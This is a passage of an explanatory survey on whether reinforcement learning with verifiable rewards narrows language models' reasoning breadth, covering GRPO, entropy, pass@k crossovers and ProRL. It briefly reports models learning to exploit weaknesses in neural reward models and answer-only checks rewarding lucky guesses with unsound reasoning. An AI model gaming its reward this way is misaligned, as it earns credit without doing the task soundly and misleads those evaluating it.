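# Loss of reasoning breadth in language models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

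## How models are trained on checkable answers, and how breadth is measured

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model writes several attempts at a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes those marked right more probable. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant. The method became widely known a few months later, when the Chinese company DeepSeek described its reasoning models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition.

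Researchers disagree about whether, along with such gains, RLVR makes models explore less broadly and settle for quick, plausible-looking answers. This question combines three claims that each need separate evidence. First, a trained model might produce fewer kinds of solution than it did before, which researchers test by sampling many attempts at the same problem and counting the different solutions. Second, it might commit to a single approach earlier in its reasoning, which can be seen only by looking inside the attempts. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, supplied the opening step of a solution and checked whether the model could finish from there. Third, it might be more confident when it is wrong, which researchers assess by measuring how often it declines to answer and how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

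Narrowing can be harmless, as when all of a model's attempts end in the one right answer. Fewer refusals are also ambiguous. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared models on factual questions. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model built on the same base as DeepSeek-R1, left 480 questions unanswered, while DeepSeek-R1 left 81. On the questions both models attempted, DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate (34.6% against 27.5%) and its confidence tracked its accuracy better, so its fewer refusals may not mean it was more reckless. Refusals can also drop with other kinds of training. A 14-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family that was trained only to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning left 102 questions unanswered, against 1,136 for the instruction-following version.

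*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sampled 256 answers per question from two small Qwen models before and after RLVR. After training, the answers to each question varied less at every level of difficulty, even on questions the original model almost never got right. On the harder questions, they often clustered on a wrong answer.

The charge that these models are "quick" has to mean that many separate attempts at a problem, however long each one is, go over the same few ideas. It can't mean that the attempts are short, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero's attempts grew longer during training, and DeepSeek describes the model checking its work and trying alternatives within a single attempt.

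### One round of training

Training starts from a base model, which here means the model before the reinforcement learning under study. It may have learned only to predict text, or it may have already been trained to follow instructions. Given a problem, the model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, picking each at random according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. One complete attempt is called a sample, or rollout. It normally consists of a chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes first, and then a final answer. Because the model picks tokens at random, two samples for the same problem can take quite different approaches.

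A verifier then decides whether the sample is correct. For mathematics, DeepSeek used a rule that compares the final answer with the known one, and for programming, a compiler runs the code against a set of test cases. Other kinds of reinforcement learning for language models use a second neural network to score answers, often one trained on human preferences. DeepSeek did not use such networks in its reasoning training because models learn to exploit the networks' weaknesses over long runs. But a simple answer check gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound derivation, and verifiers make mistakes. Pan, Liang and Lin explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) that a reward for the outcome arrives only with the last token, so it does not show which steps helped.

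The standard algorithm for turning these rewards into changes in the model is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One update goes like this:

1. The training program picks a batch of problems (32 in the case of DeepSeek-R1-Zero).
2. The current model writes a group of samples for each problem (16 in that case).
3. The verifier gives each sample a reward, say 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect.
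4. The program computes each sample's advantage: its reward minus the mean reward of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation.
5. The program adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens of samples with positive advantage become more probable and those of samples with negative advantage less so. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any probability too far at once.

Then the changed model writes fresh samples, and the cycle repeats. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 10,400 such steps.

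If the verifier accepts two samples in a group of eight, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. Each accepted sample has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each rejected sample has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Every token in a sample gets that sample's advantage, including the tokens of a mistaken step that the model later corrected.

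Dividing by the standard deviation puts extra weight on problems where nearly all samples agree, which Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a bias of the method. If only one of eight answers is accepted, it gets an advantage of +2.65. If seven are accepted, each gets only +0.38, and the one failure gets −2.65. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing about that problem from the group.

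The formula does not account for how a sample earned its reward. Suppose the verifier accepts three of the eight samples, two that use algebra and one that uses a diagram. Each gets +1.29, so training reinforces algebra twice and the diagram once, and algebra becomes more likely in the next round. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a feedback loop in which a small early lead for one correct solution can grow until that solution crowds out the rest.

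### The KL penalty and sharpening

The original form of GRPO counteracts this with a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It penalizes the model for moving away from the probabilities of a reference model, usually the model from which training began. For each of the trained model's own samples, the penalty uses the natural logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's. If the trained model gives a sample ten times the probability that the reference model does, this logarithm is 2.3. The penalty is the average of these logarithms multiplied by a coefficient β, which controls the penalty's strength.

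In practice the penalty's weight, β, is small. DeepSeek set it to 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and to 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For R1-Zero, it also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained every 400 steps, which reset the penalty to zero each time. Many later projects drop the penalty. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) omits it on the ground that its effect on reasoning tasks is often negligible or harmful.

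Optimising the penalised objective exactly, with a reward of 1 or 0, would multiply the base model's probability for every correct sample by e^(1/β), leave the incorrect ones unchanged, and then rescale all the probabilities to sum to one. At β = 0.04 the multiplier is about 72 billion. A problem that the base model solves once in a thousand attempts would then be solved almost every time, and the proportions among its correct solutions would stay the same. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, concludes that if training loses rare solutions, the cause must be learning from small groups of samples rather than the exact objective. d'Aliberti and colleagues similarly conclude that a right-or-wrong reward does not favour concentrating on one correct solution. Without a penalty, though, it does not discourage this either, since a model that always writes the same correct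 solution receives the full reward.

Much of the literature describes RLVR as sharpening, meaning that it moves probability onto solutions the base model could already produce. In a stricter sense, sharpening involves no verifier. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024), the reward is the base model's own log-probability for a response, and the optimum with a KL penalty raises the base probabilities to a power greater than one. For example, if a base model gives three solutions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, raising these to the fourth power and rescaling gives 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. If only the third solution is correct, sharpening in this sense has made the model worse, whereas a verifier would have moved probability towards that solution. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) therefore separates the two, and compares training on the base model's likelihood with training on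 a task reward. Critics who say that RLVR "only sharpens" nearly always mean the looser sense, in which the verifier adds information by choosing among solutions the base model could already produce.

### Entropy over tokens and over answers

Entropy is the measure of breadth that takes the least compute. It measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and equals minus the sum of p × ln p over all the options, where p is the probability of each option. Two equally likely options have an entropy of 0.69. The entropy falls to 0.33 when their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, to 0.06 when they are 0.99 and 0.01, and to zero when one option is certain.

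Engineers usually measure the entropy of the next-token probabilities and average it over all the positions in a sample, because the model computes those probabilities anyway. The practitioners' account *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which a search agent's token entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps while the agent stopped exploring. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) calls a large drop of this kind by its usual name, entropy collapse, and traces it mainly to tokens with positive advantages. In severe cases, samples for the same problem become nearly identical.

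Entropy can also be computed over final answers. If four of eight samples end in 12, two in 15, one in 9 and one in 20, the answer entropy is 1.21 nats. If seven end in 12 and one in 15 after training, it falls to 0.38. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so these figures would be the same if 12 were wrong.

Token entropy and answer entropy need not move together. If one early token in a 500-token sample is equally likely to start either of two methods that lead to different answers, and every later token is certain, the average token entropy is only 0.0014, yet the answers split evenly. If a model instead chooses at every position between two equally likely ways of phrasing the same thought, its token entropy is 0.69 and its answer entropy is zero. Real models show a milder version of the second case. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) measured a 1.5-billion-parameter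 model before and after a long RLVR run known as ProRL. Token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52, which on its own would suggest that the model was becoming more varied, but answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66.

Neither answer entropy nor token entropy measures how many methods a model uses. Answer entropy is the same whether the model reaches 12 by one derivation or by several quite different ones, and token entropy also reflects differences in wording between versions of the same derivation.

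### Pass@k and coverage

Most of the debate has therefore focused on pass@k, which measures success directly. It is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, averaged over a set of problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Researchers don't know p, so they have to estimate it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, draw n samples, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k). C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of k-sample subsets that contain no correct sample. With ten samples, two of them correct, and k = 5, the result is 1 − 56/252 = 0.78. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 into the first formula instead gives 0.67, and estimates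 made this way are too low on average.

Training can improve pass@1 and still lower pass@k for large k, even on a set of just two problems. Suppose the base model solves each problem with probability 0.1 per attempt, and the trained model solves one with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.001. Average pass@1 rises from 0.1 to about 0.45, but average pass@100 falls from nearly 1 to about 0.55.

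| Samples per problem (k) | Base model, pass@k | Trained model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 100 | nearly 1 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | nearly 1 | 0.82 |

On a single attempt, the trained model scores more than four times as high as the base model. The base model overtakes it by the seventh attempt, and after a hundred attempts (the last row) the base model has almost certainly solved both problems, while the trained model has usually solved only one. The trained model could still solve the second problem with enough attempts, because a language model normally gives every possible text some probability above zero, but a hundred is usually too few. What a model "can" solve therefore always depends on k, the number of attempts allowed.

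Pass@k scores also depend on the sampling temperature, a setting that makes the model's token probabilities more or less even. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 the best pass@100, because extra variety helps only when the model gets many attempts.

The standard objective in reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward is average pass@1, which ranks the trained model in the table (0.45) above the base model (0.10). Tajwar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* that this objective is a choice. If the objective were the average logarithm of the success probability, the ranking would reverse, with the base model scoring −2.30 and the trained model −3.51. They show that the gradient of the logarithm is a sum of the gradients of pass@k for every k, each weighted by 1/k, and that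 ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term.

*DeepSeekMath* found early on that reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a majority vote over many samples but did not raise pass@k. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) was the first large comparison of base and trained models by pass@k.

Coverage is a related term with two meanings. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) use it for the share of problems that at least one sample solves, which is the same as pass@k. Zhou and Li use it for the share of all known solutions to one problem that a model reaches within a fixed number of samples. Their test problem is to make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, and its solutions include 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. A model that always writes the first has a perfect pass@k but incomplete coverage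 of the solutions, so pass@k alone cannot detect a loss of variety on problems the model still solves.

d'Aliberti and colleagues point out that counting distinct correct solutions can mislead as a measure of breadth, because the count rises with accuracy. For example, one model might be right 10% of the time and split its correct answers evenly between two solutions, while another is always right but uses the same solution 95% of the time. In eight samples, the accurate model produces 1.34 distinct correct solutions on average and the inaccurate one 0.67, even though the accurate model is more repetitive. They instead measure how often two randomly chosen correct samples differ, which gives 0.50 for the inaccurate model and about 0.10 for the accurate one.

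### What varied attempts are good for

Pass@1 is the right measure for a user who wants one answer and will never ask again. Breadth matters where something can sort good attempts from bad. Chen and colleagues' programming model solved 28.8% of its test problems with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred. Brown and colleagues tested a model on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, and raised the share it repaired from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time repaired 43%. Search procedures that extend promising partial solutions also depend on variety, because searching identical branches only repeats the same attempt. Further training needs variety too, since GRPO learns about a problem only from groups that contain both successes and failures. With groups of eight, the base model in the example above would produce such a group 57% of the time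 on either problem. On the problem it now solves once in a thousand attempts, the trained model would produce one less than 1% of the time.

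## Base and RL-trained models compared over many attempts

Yue and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, released their comparison in April 2025 and presented it at the NeurIPS conference that year. They sampled each model up to 1,024 times per problem, before and after RLVR, and plotted pass@k. They concluded that the trained models were right more often but could solve fewer problems given enough attempts, and that the base model's abilities limited what training could achieve. Much of the later dispute is about whether pass@k supports that conclusion.

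### Where the curves cross

| Field | Starting models | RL-trained versions | Test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | SimpleRL-Zoo models, Oat-Zero-7B, DAPO-32B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Code-R1, DeepCoder-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
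| Visual reasoning | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | A model trained on geometry problems | MathVista and MathVision, without multiple-choice questions |

The starting models for mathematics had been trained only to predict text. Most of the trained versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a project that ran GRPO on school word problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH) and rewarded only correct answers. The starting models for programming and vision had already received other training, so those comparisons isolate the reinforcement learning step.

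Both models in a pair answered the same prompt at a temperature of 0.6, with up to 16,384 tokens per sample. The base models got no worked examples, which if anything favours the trained models, because base models often write badly formatted or nonsensical text without examples. The top-p cut-off may instead favour the base models. It keeps only the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability, so if one token holds 96%, every alternative is dropped. A model with concentrated probabilities loses more options this way than a model with spread-out ones.

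With one sample per problem, the trained models score higher than their base models. The base models catch up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of samples and then overtake them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model leads its trained version by about 9 percentage points with 128 samples per problem. On the AIME problems, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B lead their base models by nearly 30 points with one sample, but the base models still overtake them as samples increase. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and visual reasoning.

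The right-hand end of such a curve is based on little data. Yue and colleagues drew only as many samples as the largest k they plotted, so at that k each problem's estimate is 1 if any sample succeeded and 0 if none did. The AIME set has 30 problems, so one lucky sample can move the score by 3.3 percentage points.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) retested the four SimpleRL-Zoo pairs on 1,000 mathematics problems, half of them from MATH500, with 128 samples per problem. It counted a crossing as real only if the trained model was reliably ahead at some small k and reliably behind at some larger one. All four base models overtook their trained versions, at between 25 and 74 samples, but only the 7-billion-parameter Qwen pair met this standard. It did so narrowly, and no longer met it after a correction for running many tests at once.

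This weakens the original finding but does not refute it. For two other pairs with a final loss of about one point, Yang estimates only a 14% and a 52% chance of detecting the crossing with 1,000 problems. The final loss for the three Qwen pairs was about two points. Minerva was not among Yang's problems either, so the 9-point lead there remains untested.

The limit on sample length matters too, because a sample that runs out of tokens before it reaches an answer counts as wrong. Yang compared DeepScaleR-1.5B, another RL-trained model, with its base model under different limits. At 8,000 tokens, 30.6% of the base model's samples and 12.2% of the trained model's ran out, and the curves did not cross within 64 samples. At 32,000 tokens, the shares fell to 5.6% and 0.4%, and the curves crossed. Part of the trained model's advantage at 8,000 tokens came from finishing more of its samples within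 the limit.

### Whether the base model already had the solutions

Yue and colleagues first looked at accuracy problem by problem to find out where the trained model's solutions come from, since a crossing does not show this. After training, Qwen2.5-7B had more Minerva problems that it solved nearly every time and fewer that it solved only 10% or 20% of the time, but also more that it failed in every sample.

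Yue and colleagues then listed which problems each model solved at least once. Of the 30 AIME problems, with 1,024 samples each, both models solved 19, the base model alone solved 4, and the trained model alone solved none. Of the 500 MATH500 problems, with 128 samples each, both solved 462, the base model alone solved 18, and the trained model alone solved 5. When the base model was given 1,024 samples, it solved those 5 as well. They do not report doing the same for the trained model on the 18 it missed, so the comparison is uneven. In a stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

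Yue and colleagues also offer evidence from perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a model that gives every token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. They sampled 16 answers to each of two AIME problems from the trained model and computed the base model's perplexity on them. The values matched the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, so the trained model was writing text that was already fairly probable under the base model. As training continued, the base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers fell further.

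This is good evidence that training did not produce a new style of reasoning, but weaker evidence that it produced no new solutions, because an average over tokens hides rare steps. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one token to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million. That token raises the perplexity of the whole solution by about 1.4%, but the base model would almost never write the solution.

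Lin, Fang and Yan (2026), in *Steepest Paths First*, tested for latent ability more directly by changing a model's weights without using a reward. They gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B a prompt that suppresses its usual written reasoning. They then used its answers, without checking whether they were correct, to find the direction in which a small change to the weights would alter its output most. A single shift in that direction made its answers about four times as long and raised its accuracy on MATH by 13.8 points. Forty steps of GRPO raised accuracy by 26.4 points.

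The model could therefore get about half the gain without learning anything from correct answers, although Lin and colleagues used a GRPO-trained model to set the size of the shift. This is also a favourable case, because the prompt had switched off a habit the model already had. When they split up the weight changes made by GRPO itself, a handful of such directions reproduced about 60% of the gain. The remaining changes supplied nearly all the rest and also made the model better at recovering from errors planted in its reasoning. That improvement is harder to describe as the release of an old habit.

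### Six algorithms and a stronger teacher

The published models differ in training data and settings as well as in algorithm, so Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves using six algorithms: PPO, GRPO, Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO. The training data was 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics. The algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate whether a sample did better than expected.

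To compare RL algorithms, Yue and colleagues defined a sampling-efficiency gap, which is the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. On 821 held-out problems, the base model reached 69.1% with 256 samples, and the trained models reached between 23.8% and 28.1% with one, so the gap was 41 to 45 points for every algorithm. Yue and colleagues interpret the gap as how much better training could still improve pass@1. This interpretation assumes that training can't raise pass@1 above the base model's pass@256, which is disputed.

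The same runs give a milder picture of narrowing than the published models do. After 150 steps, three of the six trained models slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the held-out problems, and all six exceeded it on MATH500. The losses appeared when Yue and colleagues carried on with GRPO:

| GRPO steps | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
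|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came later. At 256 problems per step, the model had gone through the 2,000 training problems nearly 58 times by step 450. Its accuracy was then 42.5% on the training problems and 28.3% on held-out ones, so overfitting to a small training set may explain part of the decline in pass@256. These results may not apply to much longer runs on more varied problems.

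Drawing 32 samples per problem during training instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly at large k, but the base model still scored higher. Surprisingly, adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

Distillation, which trains a model to imitate solutions written by a stronger model, gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and its pass@k is well above that of its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. Oat-Zero-7B, which was trained by RL from the same base, improved on it only at small k. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore has the capacity to solve more problems than its base version can, so the limit on Oat-Zero-7B must come from how it was trained.

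The comparison is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because the teacher was a far larger model that had itself been trained with RLVR. The student was trained on solutions outside its own range, whereas Oat-Zero-7B learned only from its own samples.

Yang ran a more controlled version without a stronger model as teacher. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Yang trained four models with GRPO on 8,000 problems and a fifth by imitation on the 1,405 of them that came with reference solutions. On 3,000 new problems, all four GRPO models fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts per problem. At 4,096 attempts, they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, while the imitation-trained model solved 24 more. These differences are all small, and only the imitation-trained model's lead is statistically secure. GRPO did better than imitation at a single attempt,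 where one GRPO model gained 23 points over the base model and the imitation-trained model gained 12.

### Lucky answers and CoT-Pass@K

In mathematics, pass@k usually counts a lucky guess as a success, and a lucky guess becomes more likely with more samples. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 12% chance of hitting the right answer within 128 attempts and a 64% chance within 1,024.

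*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is why base models catch up. One of its examples is an AIME problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. Qwen2.5-32B assumes the rhombus is a square and puts the crossing point away from the origin, but still arrives at the correct answer, 480.

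Their alternative measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a sample as a success only if both its answer and its chain of thought (CoT) are correct. The calculation is otherwise the same as for pass@k. If four of ten samples have the right answer but only one of those four has a correct chain of thought, pass@5 is 0.98 and CoT-Pass@5 is 0.50.

There were too many solutions to check by hand, so Wen and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judge each one three times. They computed the score under three rules, which required approval in at least one, a majority, or all of the three checks. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a pair that Yue and colleagues had also tested.

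On ordinary pass@k, the base model again caught up with or overtook the trained model. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 samples. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because those problems appeared after the base model's training data was collected. The two models differed little on MATH500 and AMC 2023, where the base model needed few attempts to find soundly reasoned solutions to most problems. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute this to Minerva's many physics questions and free-form answers, since DAPO's training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers. But free-form answers are also harder to get right by luck, so luck does not readily explain the base model's 9-point lead on Minerva.

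A mathematical argument accompanies the measurements. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning. In a large enough group of samples, those with sound reasoning then have a positive advantage on average and the others a negative one, even though the verifier checks only the answer. For example, if 20% of samples contain sound reasoning, and these are right 90% of the time and the rest 10%, the average advantage is +1.46 for sound samples and −0.36 for unsound ones. An unsound sample that happens to be right still gets +1.69, like any other correct sample.

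This explains why training can improve reasoning on average, and Wen and colleagues found that the share of correct answers backed by sound reasoning rose from early in a training run. It does not show that the model keeps its breadth, because sound reasoning can become more common overall while the model stops finding sound solutions to particular problems.

### How far guessing explains the crossing

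Yue and colleagues checked by hand whether correct answers came with valid reasoning. On GSM8K, they took the problems that a model solved at least once but in fewer than 5% of its samples, and read every solution with a correct answer. Each model had 25 such problems. The base model reached at least one valid solution on 24 of its 25, and the trained model did so on 23 of its 25.

For AIME they first removed problems that looked guessable because Qwen2.5-7B occasionally got them right when it had to answer without any reasoning. That left 18 of the 30. The base model rarely solved 7 of these, and it had at least one valid solution on 5 of the 6 that the readers could judge. The trained model had a valid solution on 4 of 6. Removing lucky successes would therefore have lowered the trained model's score slightly more than the base model's. In visual reasoning, both models had valid solutions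 on 7 of 8 hard problems. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025), a broader study of exploration in RLVR, reports a similar result from reading a random sample of outputs. Valid reasoning generally supported the correct answers, most clearly at large k.

These checks make it unlikely that guessing explains all of the results, but six AIME problems are too few to outweigh a comparison over two full sets. The two groups also studied different models. Yue and colleagues read AIME solutions from a 7-billion-parameter pair, and Wen and colleagues scored a 32-billion-parameter pair.

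The automated judge's instructions list missing steps and incomplete justification as errors, which could count against a base model whose reasoning is correct but terse. Yue and colleagues had the same difficulty when checking solutions by hand, and left out one of the seven AIME problems because the solution skipped steps and they could not decide whether it was valid. Checking each solution three times also gives less protection than it would if the judge's errors were independent, because the same model may well miss the same mistake each time. With independent errors, a judge that wrongly approved one flawed solution in ten would approve only one in a thousand on all three checks.

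Lucky guesses matter less in programming, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found the crossing there too, so lucky answers cannot be its only cause. But the crossing does not appear in every programming comparison. Wen and colleagues point to AceReason-Nemotron, a model trained by RLVR at Nvidia, which stayed ahead of its starting model on a later version of LiveCodeBench. Yang tested two 1.5-billion-parameter models on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ and found no statistically supported crossing with an 8,000-token limit. With a 2,000-token limit, both trained models fell below their base model at every k up to 64, because more of their samples reached the limit before finishing.

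In the ICLR version of their paper, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that RLVR can extend the range of problems a model can solve. The AIME results support this for one pair of models, to the extent that the judge is reliable.

### Better attempts that are too much alike

A trained model can also have a lower pass@k than the base model at large k even though it is more capable. Suppose a problem has ten plausible methods, only one of which works. The base model picks a method at random and carries it out correctly one time in ten, so each sample succeeds with probability 0.01, and 256 samples succeed at least once 92% of the time. The trained model carries out any method correctly nine times in ten, but always picks the same one. If that method is wrong, its pass@256 is zero. A user who suggested the right method would get a correct solution from the trained model 90%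 of the time and from the base model 10% of the time.

Pass@k depends on both skill and variety, so a lower score at large k does not show which of them fell. Yang's measurements suggest that variety falls a great deal. In the controlled experiment, the base model gave an average of 18.2 different answers per problem over 256 samples, while the GRPO models gave about 4. The share of samples that ended in the most common answer rose from 51% to 83–85%. RLVR can raise or lower the success rate on an individual problem. ProRL-1.5B's base model solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128 samples. After RLVR, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

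Training raised the average success rate on that pair of problems from 11% to 41%, but reduced the number solved within 128 samples from two to one. Yang finds the same pattern more widely, with hard problems becoming easier on average and the loss at large k coming from the 2% to 3% of problems that the base model solved and the trained model never did. Yue and colleagues tried to restore variety by raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, but this recovered only part of the loss.

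*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, a paper from June 2026, explains why there may be little to gain at large k. GRPO can learn from a problem only if at least one sample in its group is correct, so the model has already solved that problem by the standard of pass@k at large k. The paper concludes that further updates on such problems cannot widen the set of solvable ones but still concentrate the model's probabilities. This argument treats each problem separately. It leaves out the possibility that practice on solved problems builds skill that carries over to unsolved ones, which a gain on new problems would require.

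### Newer and larger models

The mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested have 7 to 32 billion parameters and date from 2024 and early 2025, and most of their reinforcement learning was brief. To get closer to the best systems of the time, they also tested Magistral-Medium, which Mistral had trained from Mistral-Medium-3 by reinforcement learning alone. With one attempt per problem, it solved about 7 more AIME problems from 2024 than its starting model, and about 8 more from 2025. This lead shrank steadily as the number of attempts grew. The pattern of fading gains therefore also appears in a stronger model, but each year's set has only 30 problems, so the lead may also have shrunk because both models were running out of problems to solve.

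In Yang's cleanest test, the results differed by model size. The test used 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training data and a 32,000-token limit. Two RL-trained models of 1.5 billion parameters led their base model at one sample per problem but trailed it by about two points at 128. Of two 7-billion-parameter models, AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of its base model throughout, and Skywork-OR1-7B ended level with its own. A base model therefore does not always overtake its RL-trained version within 128 samples, but four models from different training projects are not enough to establish that size is the reason.

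Outside researchers mostly cannot make this comparison for the leading models of late 2026, because it requires the model from immediately before reinforcement learning, and companies rarely release that version of their best systems. Yue and colleagues could not test OpenAI's o1 for this reason, and they excluded the openly available Qwen3-235B because its developers had mixed reinforcement learning with other kinds of training. The older results make it reasonable to suspect that a current model repeats itself more than its base version did. But they do not show how many problems it can no longer solve as a result, and they do not support the claim that today's much larger training runs can only bring out what the base model could already do.

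## Long training runs: solutions gained against solutions lost

Most of the training runs that Yue and colleagues examined were short and covered a single field. Nvidia's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) was the strongest early evidence that a longer run on more varied tasks lets a model solve problems its base model cannot. Some researchers have since tested this idea by sampling ProRL and its base model thousands of times per problem, and others by training models on artificial tasks where they controlled what the model knew beforehand.

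### How Nvidia trained ProRL

In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on about 136,000 problems: 40,000 in mathematics, 37,000 logic puzzles, 25,000 in science, 24,000 in programming and 10,000 that tested whether it followed instructions. The logic puzzles came from Reasoning Gym, a collection of programs that generate puzzles and check the answers.

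ProRL training ran in eight stages and took about 16,000 GPU-hours. Nvidia's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* reports 2,000 steps for the first version and 3,000 for the second, compared with a few hundred for a conventional run. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run was longer, but the ProRL model is small, so sampling it thousands of times per problem takes far less compute.

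Long runs are prone to entropy collapse, so Nvidia added several safeguards. One was decoupled clipping, which sets separate limits on how far an update can raise or lower a token's probability. With a limit of 20% in both directions, an update stops pushing a token's probability up from 0.01 once it reaches 0.012. ProRL's upper limit of 40% raises that point to 0.014. A token already at 0.9 can't rise by even 20%, so the higher limit mainly helps rare tokens. Nvidia also skipped problems on which the model's samples were all right or all wrong.

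Nvidia also kept a KL penalty, with a small weight of 0.0001. As the model moved away from the reference model, the penalty came to dominate training and progress slowed. When scores stalled or fell, the team reset the reference model, as DeepSeek had for R1-Zero, and restarted the optimizer. Because of the resets, the penalty did not keep the final model close to the original base model.

Single-attempt accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points in mathematics, 14 in programming and 55 on logic puzzles. Formatting explains part of the gain on puzzles. The starting model often put its answer in a box, as is usual in mathematics datasets, but the checker required it between tags, so the model failed even simple arithmetic puzzles. Nvidia makes the stronger claim that ProRL does well on tasks where base models always fail, even with heavy sampling, but does not name these tasks.

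### Counting problems gained and lost

Wu and colleagues tested that claim in a paper first released in July 2025 and revised in February 2026. Four of its seven authors had also worked on ProRL. They drew up to 8,192 samples per problem in mathematics, up to 2,048 in most other fields and up to 16,384 on Reasoning Gym puzzles. They then sorted the problems into four groups:

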